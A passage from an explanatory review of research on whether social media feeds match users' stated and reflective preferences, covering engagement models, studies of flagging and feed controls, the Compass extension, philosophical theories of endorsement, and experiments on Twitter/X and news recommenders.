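- q is the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, which the researchers call moreishness.

While system 2 is interested, the user gains v̄ − W from each post, on average. This phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. After that, system 2 would like to leave but can't until a post fails to appeal to system 1. The user sees another p/(1 − p) posts on average and loses W on each. Therefore

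average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both amounts are zero. The table gives an invented example with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds deliberate interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
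| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |

The second and third feeds both increase the average visit from five posts to nine, but one makes the user much better off and the other worse off. A platform that sees only visit length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the original feed more moreish, visits keep getting longer until p passes about 0.91, when the user suddenly quits. The longest visits come just before that point, when the user gains nothing from them.

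Kleinberg and colleagues' main result holds for any range of content the platform could choose from. If the content that produces the most engagement isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content, or hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per post. A long series of instructional videos would do the latter if one short video could have answered the question. The researchers also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per post, maximising engagement is nearly as good for the user as maximising their benefit.

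Moreish content can benefit people, since a post that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. In the example, suppose that v̄ rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p rises from 0 to 1. The benefit then increases from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, so some appeal to system 1 makes this user better off. Beyond that point the benefit falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.94.

The model is theoretical. Its main assumption is that the deliberate self's preferences are the ones that count, which is open to dispute. The woman in Ohio might say that enjoying crash videos is as much a part of her as planning to vote. Still, the model shows that using behaviour to fill gaps in a description is safer for some kinds of content than for others. Her viewing history may be a good guide to which recipes she wants but a poor guide to which local news.

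Platforms could find out where behaviour is reliable by asking a small number of people. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after a visit and checking whether longer visits go with higher satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content probably has high value but is also very moreish. They also suggest looking at whether people come back. In their model, system 2 makes the decision to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long one.

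Even people's reactions to a single video can be misleading. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, including which videos people flagged with the "Do not recommend" or "Report" buttons. People watched flagged and unflagged videos for similar proportions of their length. They skipped many of both kinds almost immediately and watched others to the end.

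Some users saw a video twice and flagged it only the second time. On average, they watched it for 0.5 seconds the first time and 10.7 seconds the second. A system that learned from watch time alone would treat the increase as growing interest. De Toni and colleagues suspect that people were looking more closely at something they disliked before flagging it.

### When stated interests and clicks disagree

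Clicks can also differ from stated preferences because people can only click on what they see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) used six months of records from a mobile news app that asks users to select the news categories that interest them. For 698 users, Park compared these selections with each user's most-opened categories, up to a maximum of three.

The average overlap between users' stated interests and the categories they read most was only 0.23, even though the single most-read category was among the stated interests 77% of the time. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either. Someone who selects politics, sport and technology but mostly reads politics, business and health has one category in common out of five, an overlap of 0.2.

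Park also calculated how much agreement there would be by chance, in two ways. The first compared each user's clicks with another user's stated interests. The second compared each user's clicks with as many randomly chosen interests as the user had stated, with popular categories more likely to be chosen.

| Measure | Actual interests | Another user's interests | Random interests |
|---|---|---|---|
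| Most-read category is a stated interest | 77.2% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
| Average overlap | 0.228 | 0.161 | 0.137 |

Stated interests contain information about what people read, since both measures are clearly above chance. But the 77% overstates how much, because a stranger's interests would have included a person's most-read category 62% of the time. One category accounted for 69% of all clicks, which makes it easy to guess what anyone reads most.

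The low overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because it counts at most three most-read categories per user. Someone who selects ten interests and reads mostly three of them would score only 0.3, even though everything they read was on their list. Many users had also clicked on very few articles. Among those with at least five clicks, the average overlap was 0.30.

None of this shows whether stated interests or clicks are the better guide. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where a big story can draw in people who don't usually follow the subject. In the app's category sections, where readers pick a subject first, the category they clicked most had more weight in their profiles (0.195, compared with 0.122 for headlines). This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the app's layout. A click also records only that someone opened an article, and they may have regretted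 opening it.

The stated interests are also imperfect. The app keeps only the latest version, so some users may have changed their selections after making the clicks that Park compared them with. Others may have selected subjects they admire but never read about. So Park doesn't treat the mismatch as a failure of the profiles. If software changed a profile to match the clicks, it might delete an interest in science that the app had rarely given the reader a chance to pursue.

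### How rarely people correct a feed themselves

Users could settle these conflicts by correcting the feed when it gets their preferences wrong, but few do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 experts, including staff from seven major platforms. Most of the platforms said that at most a few percent of their users used any control over ranking other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its algorithmic feed.

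In the Kuaishou data, about 29% of users flagged at least one video during the month. De Toni and colleagues found that even among these users, who watched an average of 7,417 videos each, 60% flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. Flagging a video took several taps, while skipping it took one swipe.

Low use of the controls doesn't mean that people are happy with what they get, since some have never heard of them. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. When the researchers tested the button with automated accounts, it removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the recommendations that appear while a video is playing.

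Others try a control and lose confidence in it. One participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people deliberately shape their feeds, used "Not interested" less often after finding that it stopped closely related posts but not somewhat related ones. Some people who built feeds with Bonsai felt that maintaining them wasn't worth the effort.

Defaults also strongly affect whether people use a control. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of users turned the setting on when it was off by default, but 35% kept it on when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people want to hide likes, because both depend on the default. One platform at the workshop had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompting people and making the controls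 easier to find.

The few corrections people make can be valuable because they can reveal problems that clicks and viewing times hide. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it trained a model to predict dislikes and used the predictions in ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

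Written requests may be even rarer than button presses. Some workshop participants hoped that an AI assistant would make controls more popular, but others doubted that people who seldom press a button would write full sentences.

### Using behaviour as a reason to ask

Compass, the YouTube Shorts extension by Barua and colleagues, uses behaviour to decide when to ask the user a question. Suppose someone watches several video game clips and then presses "dislike" on one. Their watch time suggests they want more such clips, but the dislike suggests they want fewer. Compass then offers to create a preference for avoiding video games, which the person can accept or ignore.

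Compass finds doubtful matches for an existing preference by comparing an embedding of the preference with an embedding of a short description of each upcoming video. When their similarity is close to a cut-off, Compass asks the user whether the video fits. For example, it might ask someone who wants scientific fun facts whether a video about human culture counts.

A question like this could help the woman in Ohio after her third crash video in a row. Her viewing shows that crashes hold her attention, and her answer would show whether she wants them in her feed. She might still give the answer that sounds more respectable, but she would at least have had a chance to say that her viewing history doesn't reflect what she wants.

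In the ten-day trial, the eight people with Compass and the seven without its questions created about the same number of preferences, so people could start a description without help. Compass users later made an average of 11.50 refinements each, compared with 0.14 in the other group, and made 73 of their 92 refinements in the feed itself. Videos matching "See More" preferences made up 49.3% of Compass users' feeds and 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% in the other group.

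### Better descriptions or automatic steering

The trial can't show how much of this improvement came from the better descriptions, because Compass also steers the feed by imitating user behaviour. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats this as the user's own activity. If the feed is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos into it directly.

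The comparison version imitated behaviour once when a user created a "See More" preference, and after that only when the user pressed a button. Users pressed it fewer than two times on average, so the comparison version ran 5.9 rounds of imitation per person, compared with 21.5 for Compass. Compass also inserted 107 videos in total, which the comparison version couldn't do.

Several results suggest that steering accounted for most of the Compass feeds' advantage. These feeds already matched people's preferences well at the start of the trial and then stayed about the same. If the refinements had been the main cause, the feeds should have improved as refinements accumulated. The comparison feeds started much lower and improved by about six percentage points more per session, but didn't catch up.

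The results for unwanted videos are consistent with this. Both versions automatically hid videos that matched an "Avoid" preference, so here the feeds were steered in similar ways and the groups differed mainly in the questions. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how well the feeds respected these preferences, but with only 15 people, they could easily have missed one.

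Barua and colleagues also tested how well different forms of a preference identified the right videos. Participants judged 408 pairs of a preference and a video, and the researchers compared these judgments with the software's matches using F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. The preference's short name scored 0.76, but the score fell to 0.68 when an LLM expanded the name into a list of topics, as Compass does. Adding two example videos raised the scores to 0.79 for the name and 0.73 for the list. The test may have favoured the names, because participants saw only the name while judging. Barua and colleagues kept the lists because users can read and edit them.

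The main measure also has a weakness. It counts how many videos match a preference, so widening the preference from science to all kinds of facts could raise the count even if the videos stayed the same. A clearer experiment would give every group the same automatic steering, ask questions in only half the groups, and have people rate the videos directly.

Participants' answers to the questions were also limited mostly to topics. They seldom mentioned the variety or pace of their feeds, or compulsive watching. Barua and colleagues think this is because questions that appear in the feed draw attention to the video on the screen. Someone who wants fewer video game clips can say so when one appears, but a single clip is unlikely to make them notice that they have been scrolling for an hour.

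## Whether the feeds people get match what they would endorse on reflection

Suppose the woman in Ohio gets a feed that closely follows her description, and she likes most of the posts. A month later, she might still decide she would rather have a different feed, or none at all. Endorsing the feed would mean wanting it to keep directing her attention this way, not just liking the posts on the screen. Endorsement is harder to measure than liking, partly because philosophers disagree about what it is.

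### What it means to endorse a feed

One group of theories holds that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. He imagined a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed, clear-thinking Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory because the informed self advises the ordinary self, whose needs differ from its own. Someone who knew everything would have no use for news, but would still want their ordinary self to hear that the local school might close.

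An ideal adviser for the woman in Ohio would know every post her feed could show and how each would affect her mood, her friendships and her vote. The adviser would probably recommend the council notices, and might also recommend a few crash videos if those help her unwind and don't harm her. The theory therefore doesn't automatically favour respectable posts.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could know enough to compare different ways of living. The adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some can only be known by living them. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel. If the adviser forgets each before starting the next, it is unclear how they could compare them at the end. For example, a calm local feed may delight someone who has never followed national politics and bore someone who has just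 given it up. An adviser who has followed national politics can't fully recover the first person's view.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory requires less knowledge. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch a crash video, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Two addicts may take the same drug equally often, but one hates the craving and wishes he didn't act on it, while the other is content to have it. Two people could likewise have identical viewing histories, though one resents the crash videos and the other is happy to be someone who watches them. A researcher could not use records of their behaviour to tell them apart, but could ask them. Gary Watson pointed out the theory's weakness in 1975, which is that second-order desires are still only desires. The woman in Ohio may wish she wanted to read council minutes because her father always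 did, without ever having thought about whether she should.

In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked what an AI system should follow to serve people well. He distinguished several answers, and each would give the woman in Ohio a different feed.

| What the system follows | What her feed might contain |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Anything that matches the words "news about my community" |
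| Her intentions | News from northeast Ohio, which is what she meant |
| Her revealed preferences | Crash videos |
| Her informed preferences | What she would choose if she were rational and knew what was available |
| Her interests | What is best for her, perhaps a shorter feed that ends before bedtime |
| Values | What is morally right, such as leaving out footage of injured people |

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat stated preferences as a stand-in for what people would choose after careful thought, and consider this consistent with the last three of Gabriel's categories. But those categories can conflict, since someone might know that a shorter feed would be better for them and still prefer the longer one.

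A reasonable working standard for feeds borrows from several of these theories. A person endorses a feed if they have seen a fair sample of what it shows and leaves out, have considered what they want it for, and want it to keep choosing posts in the same way. This standard doesn't require perfect knowledge, and it leaves people free to endorse a frivolous feed.

### When reflection gives more than one answer

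Even this modest standard can produce conflicting results when the questions are fair and the answers are sincere. Suppose a researcher asks the woman in Ohio, on the Sunday before a local election, what she needs to know as a voter. After some thought, she chooses council decisions and candidates' records. On Tuesday night, when she has just finished a long shift, another researcher asks what would make her evening better. She thinks just as carefully and chooses gardens and local restaurants.

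An interviewer's suggestions can also affect what people endorse on reflection. This may have happened in the feed interviews, where participants borrowed the LLM's examples. If an interviewer mentions council votes, that may help make a reader more civic-minded, and she may later endorse a civic-minded feed as a result. Asking her whether she endorses the feed wouldn't reveal the interviewer's influence.

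Reflection can still be informative if some answers stay the same when the question is asked differently. The woman in Ohio might reject footage of injured people and insist on posts from her own county in both conversations. A designer could treat those wishes as settled and leave the balance between posts about politics and posts about gardens easy to change.

Researchers have asked people to reflect in very different ways, from answering a yes-or-no question about a tweet to spending an hour arranging posts. This may partly explain why their studies disagree. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a feed can do well on any of them without deserving its user's endorsement.

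| What the study measures | A typical question | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate liking | Do you like this post? | People can enjoy every post and regret the hour |
| Preference between feeds | Which of these two feeds do you prefer? | Both feeds may be poor |
| Recognition | Which feed follows the values you chose? | People can recognise a feed they wouldn't want to read |
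| Feeling better off | Did reading this make you better off? | People may give the answer that sounds worthwhile |
| Later endorsement | Do you still want the feed to choose posts this way? | People may have got used to the feed, or those who disliked it may have left |

The interview experiment by Popowski and colleagues used the first two measures, within minutes of the interview. The others need different experiments.

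### Tweets people engage with and tweets they ask for

If engagement is a good guide to what people want, a feed ranked by engagement should contain posts they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

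People valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they valued the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences are small. But Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did, so on politics, at least, it didn't hold their attention by giving them more of what they said they wanted.

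Readers also rated the algorithm's political tweets as much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its tweets overall were more hostile to the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. They made readers slightly happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, a combination the researchers had not expected. A single satisfaction score would not show that a person can get both more enjoyment and more irritation from the same feed.

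Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed from each person's own answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. These ten contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's ten.

This ranking existed only in the researchers' data, so nobody read it as a feed or said whether they would keep it. It was certain to match people's stated preferences because it was built from their answers. The useful finding is that ranking by those answers produced a political bias of its own, which is relevant to the objection that written preferences narrow what people see.

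### Recommending what people wish they wanted

The experiment closest to Frankfurt's theory used news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) distinguished how much people actually want to read an article from how much they would ideally want to read it. They describe the ideal preference as one a person desires to hold, which makes it a kind of second-order desire.

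To train their software, the researchers asked 898 people to rate 52 posts about articles by how much they wanted to read each article and how much they ideally wanted to. The software learned to predict the ratings for ten of the articles from how likely people said they were to read the other 42 now or save them for later. In the main experiment, new participants went through the 42 posts, and the software then recommended one of the remaining ten articles. Each participant was randomly assigned to get the article the software predicted they would most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or an arbitrary one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so that the results wouldn't reflect only the people who found it tempting.

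Of the 6,488 participants, 2,504 were in the first two groups and would have received a different article in the other group. The table compares their answers. The figures are averages on seven-point scales, except for the choice to read and the price. All the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Article people would actually want | Article people would ideally want |
|---|---|---|
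| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the "actual" one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the actual recommender's articles more but thought the ideal recommender's articles did them more good. The results didn't depend on whether people had wanted to read the article, except that the ideal recommendation made those who would have declined it slightly more willing to read similar articles in future.

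This is good evidence that the articles people enjoy most can differ from the ones they think benefit them most. It is weaker evidence about how much enjoyment people would have to give up, because the "actual" recommender was not very good at picking articles people actually wanted to read. When the two recommenders disagreed in the training data, the ideal pick scored 14.8 points higher out of 100 on how much people ideally wanted to read it, while the actual pick scored only 4.4 points higher on how much they actually wanted to read it. A platform with years of viewing data would find articles that are more tempting, and people might then enjoy the ideal ones less by comparison.

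The two recommenders would also have chosen the same article for about half of the people in the training data, even though the researchers had picked the ten articles because they produced large differences between actual and ideal ratings. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as such scales usually do, readers' average rating of how much better off they felt was just below the midpoint even for the ideal articles.

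The reported benefit may partly reflect how the question was asked. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably say that doing so was worthwhile, whether or not they ever change how they save. The researchers also asked about only a single article, within minutes of people reading it, and a person who feels better off after one article on pensions might feel nagged after 20.

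### Arranging a feed for someone else

Kim and colleagues gave people more time to think and let them arrange a whole feed. They first used a survey to find young adults with a gap between their behaviour and their stated wishes. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would, and then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality news post but gave that type of content at most one coin.

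The researchers left out the four people who showed no gap because they wanted to study how people explain it, so their final sample of 20 can't show how common the gap is. A single reaction to a low-quality post was enough to fail the test, and the two sets of posts were different, so a person might have liked one funny post from a partisan page without contradicting themselves. The "low-quality" label was also based mostly on ratings of the sources, not on participants' own opinions.

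In interviews of about an hour, the 20 participants each chose one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. They discussed which values that person's ideal feed should reflect, then ranked or discarded 15 posts. Finally, they compared the result with a feed ranked by each post's engagement on Facebook.

The feeds participants made resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Participants often mentioned accuracy and a balance of views, while only five mentioned entertainment. They mostly found their own feeds more satisfying than the feed they compared them with. But they had just spent an hour making their own, and the other feed wasn't personalised to anybody, so it was a much weaker comparison than the feeds on their phones would have been.

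Four of the 20 participants produced feeds close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they approached the task as a social media company would. The other two wanted their feeds to be educational and trustworthy but didn't know which sources were reliable. They could state their values but not apply them, so even if they had described their aims perfectly, someone else with knowledge of the posts would have had to apply them.

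Kim and colleagues used an imaginary reader to reduce the pressure to look virtuous, reasoning that people would speak more openly about a stranger's feed than about their own. But this meant participants answered a different question. One participant included posts they personally disliked so that the reader could see both sides. Deciding what a young voter ought to see is closer to values, the last row of Gabriel's list, than to saying what one would want oneself. The researchers accept that using an imaginary reader may have made people reason less as they would about their own feeds.

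### Whether people recognise their values in a feed

A feed can't match someone's values if the software fails to turn those values into a visibly different selection. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments in 2025. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. An LLM rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Each value also had a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The ranking used the sum

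score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where w is the weight and v the post's rating for each value.

Suppose the woman in Ohio gives societal security a weight of 1 and novelty, which covers excitement, a weight of −0.5. A notice about flood defences that rates 4 for security and 0 for novelty scores 4. A crash video that rates 2 for security and 6 for novelty scores −1, so it ranks below the notice, as she hoped. But an alarmed post about burglaries that rates 6 for security and 2 for novelty scores 5 and ranks first. She might correctly recognise this as a feed about security and still dislike it, because her weights don't account for tone.

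In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. Each then saw four pairs of feeds made from tweets in their own X feed. In each pair, one feed used X's order and the other ranked the tweets by a single value that the person held strongly. People correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others.

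In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. People who had changed one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. Recognition levelled off after that. Across all participants, the decline with each extra slider was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). The difference between one slider and several was statistically significant, but the researchers tested it only after seeing the pattern.

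These rates fall after allowing for lucky guesses. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart picked at random, participants actually recognised the right feed in about 52% of trials in the first experiment. In the second, they recognised it in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several. So most people who set several values probably couldn't see their choices in the resulting feed, which is a problem for any control that relies on users to notice when the feed doesn't match what they meant.

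Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that the order of the feeds people had set up was almost unrelated to X's order, and concluded that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. This finding alone doesn't support that conclusion, since sorting tweets alphabetically would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's. The researchers did not ask whether people preferred the feeds they had set up.

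Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X to rank the same 19 values, and compared each person's ranking with the values in posts from accounts the person followed. The average correlation was 0.30, so people were following accounts that broadly suited their values. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to favour the values people ranked lower (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

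Some kinds of behaviour matched people's values much better than others. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for reposts and 0.25 for likes but −0.07 for replies, perhaps because people reply to argue. Code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with unwelcome posts leads the algorithm to show more of them. They haven't tested whether it does, and their records of individual engagement covered only 149 people. If they are right, though, a platform could bring feeds closer to people's values by giving less weight to replies.

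A person's general values are still an imperfect guide to the feed they want. Someone can value humility without wanting to read about it. In the slider experiment, people who could set all 19 weights chose settings that correlated on average at only 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire. So some of the mismatch on X may be with people's ideals for life in general rather than with what they want from X.

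### Considered judgments or aspirations

Many of these researchers think stated preferences come closer than engagement to a person's considered judgment. People have a moment to think when they answer a question, but they scroll in a hurry and react to whatever provokes them. The results on political tweets and ideal articles fit this view. So does the finding that reposting, which takes a deliberate decision to pass something on, matches people's values better than replying does.

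A sceptic would reply that people often write down aspirations they don't act on. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have traditionally trusted choices over words, because what people say may not predict what they do or may be an attempt to please the researcher. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found in 2009 that customers of an online DVD service kept documentaries longer than action films before returning them. The customers apparently liked the idea of watching a documentary more than they liked starting one. In the article experiment, too, 60% of people turned down the article that the software predicted they would ideally want.

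However, failing to act on a wish doesn't prove that the wish is insincere. The woman in Ohio may ask for council minutes and never open them because crash videos keep distracting her. If so, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and her request deserves weight. Or she may ask for them because she likes to think of herself as someone who reads them. Her clicks and her description would look the same in both cases.

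We would learn more from what she does once the request has drawbacks for her. Suppose the feed shows her the minutes for a month, and she finds them dull and has fewer videos to watch. If she can then drop them in private but keeps them, the aspiration is probably her own. If she drops them with relief, it probably wasn't, or she has learned something about it. The article experiment came closest to this test when it asked what people would pay for the service, but nobody had to pay.

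The two views also imply different feed designs. If stated wishes reflect careful judgment, the software should follow them even when people click on something else. If many are aspirations, it should follow them more loosely and check from time to time whether the person still wants them. The second policy seems safer while nobody knows how many wishes are of each kind, because a mistaken aspiration can make a feed useless within a day, and people who give up on a feed they designed usually go back to one that runs on engagement.

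### Whether stated preferences narrow what people see

Another objection is that people who choose their own posts will shut out views they dislike. The study by Milli and colleagues supports this objection. Its re-ranked tweets were less partisan than the algorithm's choices almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. They were less hostile because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

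Kim and colleagues found no such narrowing. Their participants' feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did. But the 15 posts were politically mixed by design, and the participants were choosing for an imaginary reader. People may be more willing to choose a politically balanced feed for someone else than to read one themselves.

The difference could also come from how the question was asked. Milli and colleagues asked about one tweet at a time, while Kim and colleagues had people arrange a feed. A person may want to hear from the other side and still reject each hostile tweet from it. Adding up answers about single tweets would miss that wish, just as it misses a wish for variety. Milli and colleagues also had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, and civil tweets from the other side may have been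 rare among them. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and one-sidedness did not increase.

A narrower feed can still match what a person would endorse on reflection. The woman in Ohio could think carefully and decide that she wants no national politics from anyone. That might be bad for public debate, or perhaps for her own interests, but Gabriel's distinctions help separate these objections from the claim that the feed misrepresents her.

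### Endorsement over time

Most of these studies provide little evidence about the articulation gap. The interview experiment does test for a gap between what people describe and what they want, because it compared their descriptions with their reactions to the resulting feeds. Milli and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues, the survey by Kim and colleagues, and the study by Park compare stated wishes or values with engagement. In Park's study, the three news categories that people clicked most held only about 26% of the weight in their own interest profiles. Such differences could exist even if everyone described their wishes perfectly. The slider experiments test whether the software carries out people's settings in a way they can see. Khambatta and colleagues compare two kinds of wish, neither expressed as a written description.

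None of these studies follows people long enough to find out whether they still endorse a feed after using it for a while. The ten-day trial of Compass by Barua and colleagues comes closest because it aimed at reflective preferences, but a count of the videos that matched those preferences doesn't show whether people would have approved of the feed as a whole.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment, but it tested researchers' ideas of a good feed. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives. For example, one moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources. Participants didn't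 know which version they had.

On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The decline came mainly from two of the five rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have upset people or pushed out posts they valued. A feed can therefore serve a widely shared social aim while its readers like it a little less. It is unknown whether participants would have accepted this trade-off, because nobody explained it to them and asked.

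The experiment does show that outsiders can run such a test on ordinary platforms. A study of endorsement could use the same kind of extension to build people feeds from their own descriptions, with or without an interview. The study should last at least three months, since Stray and colleagues note that people take about that long to adjust to a change in ranking. At the end, researchers could show each person a sample of the items their feed had included and left out, and ask whether it should continue selecting items this way.

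Researchers would also have to track down the people who dropped out of the study. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. They found no sign that this distorted their results, but in a study of endorsement, the people who disliked their feeds would be the most likely to drop out. Because the answer may depend on the wording, the study should ask its final question in at least two versions, one about what people want to learn and one about how they want to spend their evenings.
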